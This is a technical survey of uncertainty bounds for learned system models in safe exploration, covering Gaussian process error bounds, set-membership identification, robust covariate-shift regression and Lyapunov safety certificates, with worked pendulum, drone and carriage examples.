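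In practice, engineers often use β = 2. The formula can't give a value that low with these values of R, λ and δ, because even B = 0 and no data give 3.0. At a state where σ is 0.05 newton-metres, β = 2 allows for an error of 0.10 newton-metres in the wind torque, and β = 16.3 allows for 0.81. With these allowances and a predicted wind of zero, the pendulum with the 5 newton-metre motor can certainly recover from rest at angles up to 0.52 radians for β = 2 and 0.44 radians for β = 16.3.

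Reducing the failure probability δ from 1 per cent to one in a million raises β only from 16.3 to 17.6, whereas doubling B instead raises it to 26.3. δ does not account for the chance that B is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, every implementation of the safe-exploration algorithm SafeOpt and its variants has used a heuristic instead of a proven bound, and so has lost the guarantee.

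### A Bayesian bound without B

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, avoid B by returning to the Bayesian reading. They assume that the function is a draw from the prior and that the noise is normal with a known variance. Since the possible states form a continuum, a union bound over finitely many inputs is not enough. They lay an imaginary grid with spacing τ over the inputs, apply the union bound to the grid points, and use Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. The error is then at most:

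√( 2 ln(M/δ) ) σ(x) + Δ(τ)

M is the number of grid points. Δ(τ) allows for how much the function, the posterior mean and the posterior standard deviation can change between grid points.

The Lipschitz constant of the unknown function may come from physics. Otherwise, it can be derived from the prior. If the kernel is smooth enough, the slope of a random draw from the prior is itself a Gaussian process, so one can calculate a bound that the slope will exceed only with a small probability. That probability adds to δ.

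The grid has to be extremely fine. Suppose one input ranges over ten length scales, with 100 measurements, a noise variance of 0.01 and δ = 0.01. With a grid spacing of a thousandth of a length scale, the factor in front of σ is 5.3, but the guaranteed limit on how much σ can change between grid points is about 3.5, which is useless because σ never exceeds 1. With a spacing of a billionth of a length scale, the factor is 7.4 and Δ is only about 0.03. No computer has to build this grid, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of M.

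A factor of 7.4 is less than half of 16.3, but it holds for one data set rather than at all times, and it depends on the prior being right. Lederer and colleagues consider their assumption weaker than a limit on the RKHS norm, because the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel contains only analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on a short stretch determine all the others. They overstate the difference, since draws from a prior with that kernel are also infinitely differentiable, as Srinivas and colleagues note. The sudden force when a robot's foot hits the floor fits neither assumption. In their 2021 paper, Lederer and colleagues make the prior less arbitrary by fitting its settings under constraints based on what an engineer knows about the function's slopes.

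Tokmak and colleagues also treat the function as random but do not require a Gaussian process. They generate many random functions that agree with the data up to random noise, and use the highest and lowest values at each controller setting as the bounds. A result from optimisation theory gives the number of functions they need, which is about 9,000 for 100 settings, one measure of performance and one of safety, a 95 per cent probability and 99 per cent confidence in the sampling. They used the method to tune a real Furuta pendulum, which swings from a motor-driven rotating arm, in 20 rounds without a safety violation. The guarantee assumes that the true function follows the same distribution as the generated ones. They acknowledge that this distribution is a modelling choice and generally differs from the Bayesian posterior, so a correct prior would not by itself justify the assumption.

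### Noise with a hard limit

If the noise can never exceed a known size, a bound can do without a failure probability. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, derive the narrowest bound that such assumptions allow. For N measurements with noise between −w and w, one version of their scaling factor is:

β² = B² + N w²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

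If the noise is energy-bounded, meaning the engineer knows only a limit on the sum of all squared noise values, that limit replaces N w². Every positive λ gives a valid bound, and searching over λ gives the narrowest one. If each measurement has its own noise limit, the search uses a separate λ for each. The bounds hold even if the noise is biased, correlated or chosen by an adversary. This matters for wind, which can push in the same direction for minutes.

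With B = 10, w = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the first two terms give an upper limit on β of 14.1 for 100 measurements and 33 for 1,000, and the third term lowers β further. Unlike the posterior standard deviation, this β depends on the measured values y, because fitting values that only a complex function could produce takes up part of the complexity that B allows. A negative β² would mean that no function and noise within the stated limits could have produced the data, so B or w was too small, but a positive β² does not show that they are large enough.

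Lahr and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated drone in a wind that was stronger horizontally than vertically. The task was to learn residual accelerations in two directions from the tilt angle. A standard solver took 0.66 seconds on average to find the optimal bound with 100 measurements, and about 300 seconds with 1,000. Both times are far too long for a controller with 20 milliseconds between steps, but the controller could use any fixed λ and improve the bound when time allows.

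Reed and colleagues also give a bound with no failure probability, by assuming that every noise value pushes the prediction in the worst direction. This bound does hold at all inputs at once, because there are no failure probabilities to add up across inputs.

### Noise that is not normal

Far from the data, the bound from the thesis is needlessly wide. The posterior mean there is 0 and σ is 1, so the error bound in the worked example is 16.3. But with a prior variance of 1, a function with a norm of 10 can't exceed 10 in magnitude anywhere, so the error can't either. The other 6.3 is an allowance for noise, although the noisy measurements have almost no influence on the prediction there.

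The excess comes from the third step of the proof, which separates the noise from the weights that the prediction gives to the measurements. Teutsch and colleagues keep the two together, so the noise term becomes small wherever the weights are small. They then need a grid, as Lederer and colleagues do, to cover all inputs. Their method gives separate bounds for four kinds of noise:

- sub-Gaussian noise
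- noise with a hard limit, where a known variance can narrow the bound further
- sub-exponential noise, which has more frequent extreme values, as some errors in wind power forecasts do
- noise about which the engineer knows only a limit on the variance.

The last bound assumes the least, but it is often too wide to use because it grows with the square root of the number of grid points. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) uses the variance differently. Its inequality is of the same kind as the one in the fourth step of the proof, and it allows the limit on the variance to change as data arrive.

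In simulations with up to three inputs and 1,000 random measurements, the bound by Teutsch and colleagues was always narrower than the one from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. The comparison is not quite fair, because their theorem assumes the measured inputs are fixed in advance. The thesis's bound also holds when a controller chooses each input in response to earlier noise, as happens when it learns while running.

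They also compared the bounds in a control task with one state x and one input u. The known model is 0.5x + u − 1, the residual is exp(−x²) sin(10x), and the next state must be at least 0.05x. At each state, the controller looks for the input that minimizes its objective while satisfying this constraint even in the worst case that the error bound allows. The "success rate" is the share of 1,000 test states at which such an input exists, so it measures how rarely a conservative bound leaves the controller with no allowed input, not how often the system stays safe.

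With sub-Gaussian noise, the thesis bound had the lowest success rate throughout. A second bound from the 2021 paper by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, which requires independent noise, did better than the new bound by less than 1.1 per cent when data were scarce. But its noise factor grows with the square root of the number of measurements, and the new bound soon did better. After 1,000 measurements, the new bound also gave the lowest control costs, close to those of a controller given the exact residual.

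With sub-exponential noise, the new bound for such noise ended with a success rate of 71.6 per cent. The bound that uses only the variance never yielded a certified input, and neither did an older bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan for noise with frequent extreme values. Teutsch and colleagues improved the older bound, but its success rate still fell to zero after 50 measurements.

As printed, the experiment violates its assumption that the residual's norm is at most B = 1. The residual is 0.98 at x = 0.157 and −0.98 at x = −0.157, and these points are more than six length scales apart. By the calculation behind the table of norms above, every function that takes these two values has a norm of at least 1.38. The results still show which bounds are more conservative, but none of the guarantees applies to this residual. Choosing B is even harder for a real machine, where the function is unknown,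 than in this simulation, where it is known.

### What the user must know in advance

All of these bounds require a kernel or some other model of the function. Their other requirements differ:

| Bound | What is random | Where and when it holds | What the user must know besides the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, Bayesian | Function and noise | All inputs in a finite set, all times | That the prior is right; the variance of normal noise |
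| Srinivas and colleagues, frequentist | Noise | All inputs and times | B; a hard limit on the noise; the maximum information gain |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | Noise | All inputs and times | B; R; the maximum information gain |
| Abbasi-Yadkori, as given by Fiedler and colleagues | Noise | All inputs and times | B; R |
| Lederer and colleagues | Function and noise | All inputs, one data set | That the prior is right; the variance of normal noise; a Lipschitz constant, unless the prior supplies it |
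| Tokmak and colleagues | Function, noise and generated samples | All settings in a finite set, each time separately | How to generate functions and noise like the real ones |
| Reed and colleagues, probabilistic | Noise | Each input separately, one data set | B; a hard limit on independent noise |
| Lahr and colleagues | Nothing | All inputs and data sets | B; a hard limit on the noise or its energy |
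| Teutsch and colleagues | Noise | All inputs and times, if the measured inputs are fixed in advance | B; the type of noise and its parameters |

An engineer can estimate the size of sensor noise by holding the machine still and recording the readings, but there is no such test for B. Measurements give a lower bound on the norm, as the two values of the residual did above, but they can't give an upper bound, because the function may have a narrow spike that no measurement has hit. The upper bound has to come from knowledge of the machine, and Fiedler and colleagues consider it very difficult to derive from what an engineer could reasonably be expected to know.

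## Robust regression for tasks unlike the training data

The bounds above require an engineer to choose a kernel and usually a limit B on the complexity of the residual, and measurements cannot confirm either choice. Liu and colleagues, who simulated the pendulum in the wind, instead fit the residual with a neural network. They estimate the network's uncertainty with robust regression, a method for predicting at inputs that were rare in the training data. A controller constantly needs such predictions while it explores.

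### Three meanings of "robust"

In statistics, robust regression usually means regression that resists outliers. If nine readings of the wind torque are 0.3 newton-metres and a sensor fault makes the tenth 5, the mean is 0.77 but the median is still 0.3. Outlier-resistant methods behave like the median, so a few bad measurements can't pull the prediction far. These methods don't help at inputs where no measurements were taken.

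In control engineering, a robust method often has to work for every model that is consistent with the data and a hard limit on the noise. Finding all these models is called set-membership identification. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) defines the set as all parameters that can reproduce the data exactly with some permitted sequence of noise values. For the earlier straight line g(x) = wx, with noise of at most 0.1 newton-metres, a reading of 0.3 at 0.5 radians means that the slope w lies between 0.4 and 0.8. A reading of 0.75 at 1 radian puts it between 0.65 and 0.85, so the two together leave 0.65 to 0.8. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026) describes the aim as minimising the worst-case error. Here that means choosing the midpoint, 0.725, which is wrong by at most 0.075.

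This result has no failure probability, but it depends on the assumed noise limit. If the limit is too low, the set can exclude the true slope. If the limit is too high, the set stays wide however many measurements there are, because the set shrinks only when the noise comes close to the limit.

*Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) applies the idea to functions with a known Lipschitz constant, which gives an upper and a lower limit on the residual at every input. It also estimates the noise limit from the data. It finds the smallest value that keeps the upper limit above the lower one at every measured point, then adds a small margin. But the smallest value is only the least noise that can explain the data so far, and a later gust may exceed the estimate. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) assumes sub-Gaussian noise instead of a hard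 limit, and constructs a set that contains the true parameters with high probability. The bound by Lahr and colleagues in the previous section is also a set-membership bound, with B limiting the functions.

The third meaning comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) describes as minimising the worst-case loss over a set of distributions. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, argue that the result is too cautious if the set allows every possible joint shift in inputs and outputs. The robust regression that Liu and colleagues use belongs to this family, but it takes the new task's inputs as given and considers the worst case only for the outputs.

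### A drone that has only landed slowly

Suppose a drone has made many slow landings and now has to make a fast one. The air follows the same laws in both cases, so the same height and speed should produce the same force. Only the frequency of each combination of height and speed changes. This is called covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same.

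The density ratio measures the size of the shift at each input x:

ρ(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

Here p_train is the probability density of the inputs in the training data, and p_new is their density in the new task. If fast descent close to the ground makes up 1 per cent of the states in the slow landings and 30 per cent of those in the fast one, the density ratio there is about 30. If the drone has never descended that fast, the ratio is infinite. (Guo and colleagues use the same name for the inverse, the training density divided by the new one.)

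The relation between input and output can also change without anyone noticing. In Liu and colleagues' drone model, the residual depends only on position and velocity. But the cushion of air under a drone also depends on how hard its rotors push, and they push harder at a given height and speed if the drone brakes late. The same input therefore leads to different forces in slow and fast landings, so the difference between them is more than a covariate shift.

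Learning produces distribution shifts. *L₁-DRAC* (2025), a paper on distributionally robust adaptive control, lists these sources of shift: moving from a simulator to a real machine, starting from different conditions, and replacing the policy that collected the data with an optimised one. A safe-exploration algorithm changes its manoeuvre after every run, so the last kind of shift occurs each time.

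The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss at each training input by the density ratio. Among 1,000 measurements from the slow landings, the 10 fast ones would carry 30 per cent of the total weight. Liu and Ziebart (2014) explain in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* that this method often goes wrong because a few heavily weighted points dominate the fit, and a different random sample would have given different points. The model also tends to be too confident at the new inputs. Known error guarantees for the method require the average weight under the new distribution to be finite, which can fail even when both distributions are normal if the new one is wider.

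### The worst case that fits the data

Liu and Ziebart proposed a different approach for classification, and Chen, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Covariate Shift Regression*, extended it to regression. They treat prediction as a game. The estimator chooses a distribution P(y|x) for the output y at each input x. An imaginary adversary then chooses the "true" distribution Q(y|x) to make that prediction look as bad as possible. The score is the relative log-loss, averaged over the inputs of the new task:

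min over P, max over Q: E[ log P₀(y|x) − log P(y|x) ]

Log-loss, −log P(y|x), is high when the estimator gave a low probability to the output that occurred. The engineer chooses a base distribution P₀, usually a broad normal distribution, and subtracts its log-loss from the estimator's to measure how well the estimator predicts relative to P₀.

For regression, the adversary can choose any Q whose averages of y² and of y times each feature φ(x) match those in the training data to within a small slack η. The solution follows in four steps.

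1. The order of the two players can be reversed without changing the value of the game, so suppose the adversary moves first.
2. Log-loss is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one, so the estimator's best reply is P = Q. The score is then minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P₀, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.
3. The adversary wants a high score, so it picks the Q that is closest to the base distribution on the new inputs and still matches the training averages.
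4. This is an optimisation problem with constraints, and a Lagrange multiplier θ sets the weight of each constraint. The divergence counts in proportion to p_new(x) and the constraints in proportion to p_train(x), so at each input only their ratio matters.

If the base distribution is normal with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the solution is also normal. Guo and colleagues give its mean and variance, which in the present notation are:

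1/σ²(x) = 1/σ₀² + 2θ₁/ρ(x)

μ(x) = σ²(x) ( μ₀/σ₀² − 2θ₂·φ(x)/ρ(x) )

As in Bayesian linear regression, precisions add up. The first term is the precision of the base distribution, and the second is the evidence from the training data, divided by the density ratio. Suppose the base has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the fitted model at some input gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 when the density ratio is 1. With the same θ, other density ratios give:

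| Density ratio | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1 |

Where the training data are scarce relative to the new task, the prediction returns to the base distribution, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior. In the classification version, it returns to equal probabilities for all classes. Importance weighting instead extrapolates from whatever data there are.

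Fitting adjusts θ until the model's averages over the training inputs match the measured averages. This also maximises the expected log-likelihood on the new task, without any measured outputs from that task, because the density ratio inside the model cancels the ratio that converts an average over new inputs into an average over training inputs.

Copying the base distribution gives a relative loss of 0, so the solution is never worse than the base on average over the new inputs if the true outputs match the training averages. With few averages to match, though, it may not be much better. Liu and Ziebart found that the solution tends to make its confident predictions at inputs that are rare in the new task, where confidence adds little to the average loss. Additional features, such as squares and products of the inputs, reduce this effect. Liu and colleagues train a neural network and use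 its last hidden layer as the features.

### From prediction error to tracking error

Liu and colleagues prove two bounds on the prediction error. The first limits its average square on the new task, with probability at least 1 − δ:

E_new[(y − μ(x))²] ≤ W [ v + η + 4D·C + 3D² √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) ]

W is the largest density ratio. It appears because an average over the new inputs equals a weighted average over the training inputs, with no weight above W. The bracketed expression bounds the error on inputs like the training data. In it, v is an upper bound on the model's predicted variance at the training inputs, N is the number of measurements, and D is the largest difference between any two functions the network can represent. C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well those functions can fit pure noise.

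The second bound limits the largest error instead. If the true residual has Lipschitz constant L, the network has Lipschitz constant L′, and every new input lies within a distance r of the training data, the error is at most:

√v + √η + (L + L′) r

If √v = 0.1, η is negligible and the Lipschitz constants are 2 newton-metres per unit of distance, the error at a distance of 0.1 is at most 0.5 newton-metres.

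A further theorem turns the model error into a tracking error, the distance between the planned motion and the real one. The controller subtracts the predicted wind torque and corrects deviations by feedback. For a pendulum with a 1-kilogram mass on a 1-metre rod, let s be the error in angular velocity plus Λ times the error in angle. With a feedback gain K, s changes at the rate −Ks plus the model error. If the model error never exceeds ε, then:

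- s settles within ε/K
- the angle error settles within ε/(KΛ)
- the velocity error settles within 2ε/K.

The square root of the sum of the squares of the last two gives a tracking error of at most γε, with γ = (1/K) √(1/Λ² + 4). For K = 5 and Λ = 2, γ is about 0.41. If a pendulum swings to 1.0 radian and its limit is 1.5, the margin is 0.5 radians, so the model error can be at most 0.5/0.41, or about 1.2 newton-metres. With the constants above, the second error bound then allows new states up to about 0.28 from the training data.

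This is more cautious than necessary, because the tube adds the velocity error to the angle error even though the safe set limits only the angle. The angle error alone is at most a tenth of the model error, so the pendulum could tolerate a model error of 5 newton-metres. The proof derives this tighter bound as an intermediate step, but the algorithm does not use it.

The theorem gives a limit that the error approaches over time. The error stays within this limit from the beginning if the pendulum starts exactly on its planned motion, but may exceed it at first otherwise. The theorem also assumes that the motor can deliver any torque the controller commands. The 5 newton-metre motor from the earlier examples could not hold the rod at 1 radian, where gravity exerts a torque of 8.2 newton-metres.

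### The pendulum and the drone

Both experiments are simulations that follow the procedure from the first section. The algorithm carries out the most ambitious planned motion whose tube stays inside the safe set, then retrains the model.

The simulated wind torque on the pendulum follows a quadratic air-drag law. The tracking error fell from run to run, even as the swings grew.

The simulated drone started at a height of 1.5 metres and had to land quickly without hitting the ground at more than 1 metre a second, which counted as a crash. The simulator's aerodynamics came from a four-layer neural network trained on real flight data. The algorithm began with slow descents and moved on to faster ones without a crash. Liu and colleagues also ran a version of the algorithm with multitask Gaussian processes, which model several output components together, using two common kernels. The drone landed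 faster with robust regression than with the Gaussian processes.

The comparison does not show that robust regression is generally better. The "true" aerodynamics were a neural network, which favours a learner that is also a neural network. Liu and colleagues found the kernels hard to tune, so poor tuning may explain part of the difference. Landing time also depends on how soon an algorithm allows fast manoeuvres, so an algorithm can land sooner by underestimating its error, and it would not crash if the simulated aerodynamics happened to be mild enough.

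### What the algorithm leaves out of the proof

The first error bound limits the average squared error, but the tracking theorem requires a bound on the largest error at any input. An average squared error of 0.01 allows an error of 1 newton-metre at 1 per cent of the inputs, or 10 newton-metres at one input in 10,000. Feedback would compensate for a very brief error, so a proof based on the average might be possible for short runs, but the tracking theorem does not provide one.

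The first bound also needs a lot of data. With D = 1, δ = 0.05, W = 30 and 1,000 measurements, the last term in the bracket is 0.13. Multiplying it by W gives 3.9, although two functions in the class can never differ by more than 1. Reducing this product alone to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million measurements, or more than eight hours of data at fifty measurements a second. The measurements would also have to be independent, which successive states of a moving drone are not.

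The second bound covers the largest error, but using it requires knowing the Lipschitz constant of the true residual. Engineers can limit the network's constant with spectral normalisation, which restricts how much each layer can amplify its input, but they can't limit the true residual's constant because it depends on how the air behaves.

Both proofs also wrongly assume that (y − μ)² is never larger than |y² − μ²|, which is false whenever the prediction μ has the wrong sign. If y = 1 and μ = −1, the first expression is 4 and the second is 0. The second proof also replaces the largest error at a training input with an average. If the measurements are exact, using the errors on the training data instead of the model's predicted variance repairs both bounds. The first bound then uses the average squared error, and the second uses the largest error.

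Liu and colleagues did not evaluate either bound in their experiments, because the upper limit is hard to compute. They replaced the model error ε with β times the largest predicted standard deviation along the planned motion, with β = 0.5 for the pendulum and β = 1 for the drone. Their justification assumes that the true residual is a draw from the predicted distribution. Even then, at a given input, it would lie within half a standard deviation of the mean only 38 per cent of the time, and within one standard deviation 68 per cent of the time. Using the largest standard deviation widens the margin at most states of the run, but the run has many states at which the residual could exceed it.

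The assumption also fits badly with the derivation. The predicted distribution is a worst case for average log-loss among distributions that match a few averages, but the game does not ensure that the true residual is drawn from it. In a region without data, the prediction is the base distribution. For the pendulum, the base had a variance of 0.5, so before the first run the algorithm allowed for a wind torque of at most 0.35 newton-metres, and the safety of the first swing depended on the engineer's guess about the wind.

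The shortcut drops the first bound's terms for the amount of data. The density ratio compares proportions rather than counts, so it is about the same for a drone that has made a hundred slow landings as for one that has made ten. A flexible network that fits ten landings perfectly may output a small standard deviation with little justification. In a Gaussian process, by contrast, additional measurements directly reduce the standard deviation.

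Finally, the algorithm evaluates the standard deviation only on the planned path, but the theorem requires a bound on the error wherever the machine goes, including the rest of the tube. Evaluating the same model there would not be enough, because the predicted standard deviation becomes very small where the new task has a low density (see the table above), and states just off the planned path have a low density by construction. The model would need to be fitted for a target distribution that covers the whole tube.

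### Estimating the density ratio

All this assumes that the density ratio is known. Liu and colleagues estimate it by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. They report that the ratio stayed bounded throughout exploration, but this result depends on the width of the bumps. A single planned motion is a curve with no area in the space of states, so its true density ratio is infinite unless it repeats an earlier path exactly. Wide bumps make the new and earlier paths overlap, so the estimated ratio looks moderate. Like the length scale of a Gaussian process, the width therefore determines how far from the data the model remains confident.

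A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from new ones. If there are equal numbers of each and the classifier gives an input a 90 per cent chance of being new, its density ratio is 9. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) uses logistic regression for this and adds a penalty that keeps the ratios from becoming extreme.

Guo and colleagues measured how much the estimate matters. They used robust regression for policy evaluation, which means predicting how well a new policy would do from data that another policy collected. In 1,260 test conditions built from nine classification datasets, they compared several families of methods. One family corrects for shifts in both the situations and the actions, and another corrects only for the actions:

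| Family that was most accurate | Density ratio known | Density ratio estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regression, full correction | 607 | 161 |
| Robust regression, actions only | 372 | 690 |
| All others | 281 | 409 |

With an estimated ratio, the theoretically correct version usually performed worse than the one that ignores part of the shift. Robust regression still did better in about two thirds of the conditions, but these tests measured average accuracy and did not involve a machine that could crash.

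Other work tries to make the correction less sensitive to the ratio. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) combines an estimated ratio with a separate model of the outputs, and the result converges to the truth if either does. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) proves near-optimal error rates for estimating ratios with no upper limit, and finds that the error under covariate shift depends mainly on how often very large ratios occur. Both results concern averages or long-run accuracy. Conformal methods also use density ratios to adjust for shift, but they use them to set the width of prediction regions.

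### Planning with a stated risk

Liu and colleagues choose from a fixed pool of motions, whereas *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (Nakka, Liu and colleagues, 2020) computes the motion. Its planner uses the mean and variance from robust regression to predict how uncertainty about the state grows during the motion. It requires the chance of breaking each safety constraint to stay below a set risk α.

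For a risk of α, the planner keeps the predicted state √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations away from each obstacle. This is enough for every distribution with the given mean and variance, so the planner does not need Liu and colleagues' assumption that the state is normally distributed. For a risk of 5 per cent, the distance is 4.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution. But the mean and variance still have to be right, and Nakka and colleagues simply assume that the prediction error stays within a limit with high probability, citing the earlier paper.

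They tested the planner on a simulated 17-kilogram spacecraft robot with eight thrusters and unknown friction, which moves in a plane around obstacles. It began with 40 data points from a small safe area. An "information" plan aimed for states where the model was uncertain, a "performance" plan saved fuel, and a "nominal" plan ignored uncertainty. The table gives the number of collisions in 1,000 runs with a risk setting of 5 per cent:

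| Plan | First round of learning | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 227 | 107 |
| Performance | 51 | 38 |
| Nominal | 699 | 563 |

Taking uncertainty into account and learning both helped, but even after 15 rounds, the runs that explored most collided more than twice as often as one might expect from the 5 per cent setting. This is partly because the setting applies to each moment separately, not to the whole 40-second run. Nakka and colleagues also blame errors in the learned model and thrusters that had reached their maximum force.

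They therefore added a safety filter, which overrides the controller when the robot comes too close to an obstacle. The robot avoided the obstacles in all 20 runs with the filter. That is encouraging, but a robot that collides in 5 per cent of runs would also complete 20 runs without a collision 36 per cent of the time. The friction was also an easy residual to learn because it was proportional to speed.

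### When the model cannot fit exactly

The first bound of Liu and colleagues multiplies the whole training error by W, including any error that remains because no function in the model class matches the truth. More data does not remove this error. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) prove in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* that, with ordinary least squares, it can grow by the full factor of W.

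Suppose the class contains two functions, one wrong by 0.1 newton-metres everywhere and the other exactly right at 96 per cent of the training inputs but wrong by 0.5 at the remaining 4 per cent. Both have an average squared error of 0.01, so a tiny difference can make least squares pick the second, even with unlimited data. If the new task consists only of the remaining 4 per cent, the density ratio there is 25, and the second function's average squared error rises by the same factor, from 0.01 to 0.25, while the first function's stays at 0.01.

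Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares functions in pairs and counts only the inputs where the two differ by more than a threshold. It then chooses the function with the best worst-case result across its comparisons. In the example, the threshold is 0.3, so only the 4 per cent of inputs count, and the method chooses the function with the smaller error on them. Unlike robust regression, it needs no information about the new task.

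In general, its average squared error on the new task is at most 17 times the square of the smallest achievable error limit, plus a sampling term. The factor of 17 does not depend on the density ratio, so the guarantee improves on the worst case of least squares only when the ratio exceeds 17. The sampling term still grows with the density ratio, which Amortila and colleagues note is unavoidable in their setting.

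Guo and colleagues bound the error on a new task when some of its inputs have no training data. Their bound has one part for the share of the task that the data cover and another for the rest, where the prediction is the base distribution. Suppose the data cover 80 per cent of the new task, with a largest density ratio of 5 and a training term of 0.01. If the base has an average squared error of at most 1, the bound is 0.8 × 5 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24, of which 0.2 comes from the uncovered share. The bound stays finite where importance weighting fails, but only because the engineer has supplied a limit on the base's error.

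Disagreement-based regression also limits how often large errors occur, which is closer to what a controller needs than a limit on average error. With 1,000 candidate functions, a smallest achievable error limit of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 10 million independent measurements, errors above 0.4 occur at no more than 0.04 per cent of the training inputs. A density ratio of 25 raises that limit to about 1 per cent of inputs in the new task. The method does not limit the size of those errors. Amortila and colleagues also write that it does not appear to be computationally tractable.

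## How a bound on prediction error becomes a safety proof

If a uniform error bound holds, the true next state lies within βσ(x, u) of the predicted one at every state x and input u. Four main methods from control theory can turn this bound into a safety proof: Lyapunov functions, control barrier functions, reachability analysis, and predictive control with tubes.

### The same bound at two states

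A carriage on a rail has to stay within 1 metre of the centre. In each time step, the motor moves it by u, which can be up to 0.3 metres in either direction, and the wind moves it by an unknown amount g(x) that depends on its position:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + g(x(t))

The model predicts no wind, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.05 metres everywhere. With β = 2, the error bound is 0.1 metres.

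Suppose a learning policy commands a move of 0.2 metres to the right. From x = 0.5, the carriage will end up between 0.6 and 0.8, so the controller can allow the move. From x = 0.8, it will end up between 0.9 and 1.1, which could be past the limit at x = 1, so the controller can allow a move of at most 0.1 metres. The error bound is the same in both cases, but the carriage starts closer to the limit in the second.

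Checking one step ahead is enough here because the motor is stronger than any wind the bound allows. Even from the end of the rail, a full move inwards leaves the carriage at most 0.8 metres from the centre. If the error bound were 0.4 metres, the wind might push harder than the motor and could drive the carriage off the rail from any starting point. Machines with momentum have this problem even when the error bound is small, as with the car and the fallen tree. The hard part is finding a set of states in which the controller can keep the machine forever, and the four methods differ mainly in how they find it.

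Probability plays the same role in all of them. The error bound holds at all inputs and all times with probability at least 1 − δ. If it holds, it follows deductively that the carriage never leaves the rail. The chance that the carriage ever leaves is therefore at most δ, however long it runs. A bound that holds only for each state separately would not support this argument.

### Lyapunov functions

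A Lyapunov function v assigns zero to a target state and a positive number to every other state. If a policy lowers v at every step, the state moves towards the target, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. For many mechanical systems, the energy is a suitable v. An inverted pendulum's potential energy is greatest at its upright target, so Berkenkamp and colleagues instead use the policy's estimated total future cost, assigning higher costs to states far from upright.

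The level set V(c) contains all states where v is at most c. If v decreases at every state in V(c) except the target, the system can't leave V(c), because v would have to rise above c. V(c) is then a region of attraction, a forward-invariant set in which every trajectory converges to the target. To respect a limit such as 1.5 radians, the engineer also has to choose c small enough that V(c) lies within the limit.

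The controller doesn't know the true next state, so Berkenkamp and colleagues use an upper limit on v there:

U(x) = v(predicted next state) + L_v β σ(x)

L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v, and σ(x) is the posterior standard deviation at x under the policy's input. Since a computer can't check infinitely many states, they lay a grid over them so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point in V(c), they then require:

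U(x) < v(x) − L_v (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1) τ

L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The term with τ is a margin for the states between grid points, and it has two parts:

- At a state up to τ away from the grid point, v differs by at most L_v τ.
- The state and the policy's input together differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state therefore differs by at most L_f times that, and v at the next state by at most L_v times as much again.

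If the condition holds at the grid points and the error bound is true, v also decreases at every state between them. A poor choice of v makes the certified region smaller but can't cause a dangerous region to be certified.

In the carriage example, the policy u = −0.3x stays within the motor's limits and gives a predicted next state of 0.7x. If v = x², its Lipschitz constant on the rail is 2, so U(x) = 0.49x² + 0.2. Ignoring the grid margin, this is less than x² only if the carriage is more than 0.63 metres from the centre. A direct calculation shows that the next position is at most 0.7|x| + 0.1 from the centre, so the carriage moves closer whenever it is more than a third of a metre away. The first bound is looser because it uses a slope of 2 everywhere, while v is that steep only at the ends of the rail. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore use local Lipschitz constants in their experiment.

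Neither calculation shows that v decreases near the centre, because v(x) there is smaller than any fixed margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues handle this by treating the initial safe policy's region as having passed the test. That can't strictly be true where v(x) is below the margin, because passing would require v to become negative. The proof of exact convergence to the target therefore has a gap, but safety requires only forward invariance, whose proof is easier to repair. For instance, a carriage within a third of a metre of the centre will still be within that distance after the next step.

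The grid is the main computational burden. If the wind has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2, the margin for the carriage is about 5.1τ, and keeping it down to 0.01 takes about 510 grid points. The same resolution takes about 260,000 points for two state variables and 2 × 10¹⁶ for six. But the check doesn't have to run in real time, because a certified policy can control the machine for as long as necessary while the computer works on a better one.

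The learning algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the policy to lower its predicted cost, with a penalty for breaking the condition on v.
2. Find the largest c for which the new policy passes the test. If the region has shrunk, the algorithm can go back to the old policy.
3. Among the states and inputs in V(c) that lead back into V(c) even in the worst case, choose the one with the most uncertain outcome.
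4. Take the machine there, measure what happens, and update the Gaussian process.

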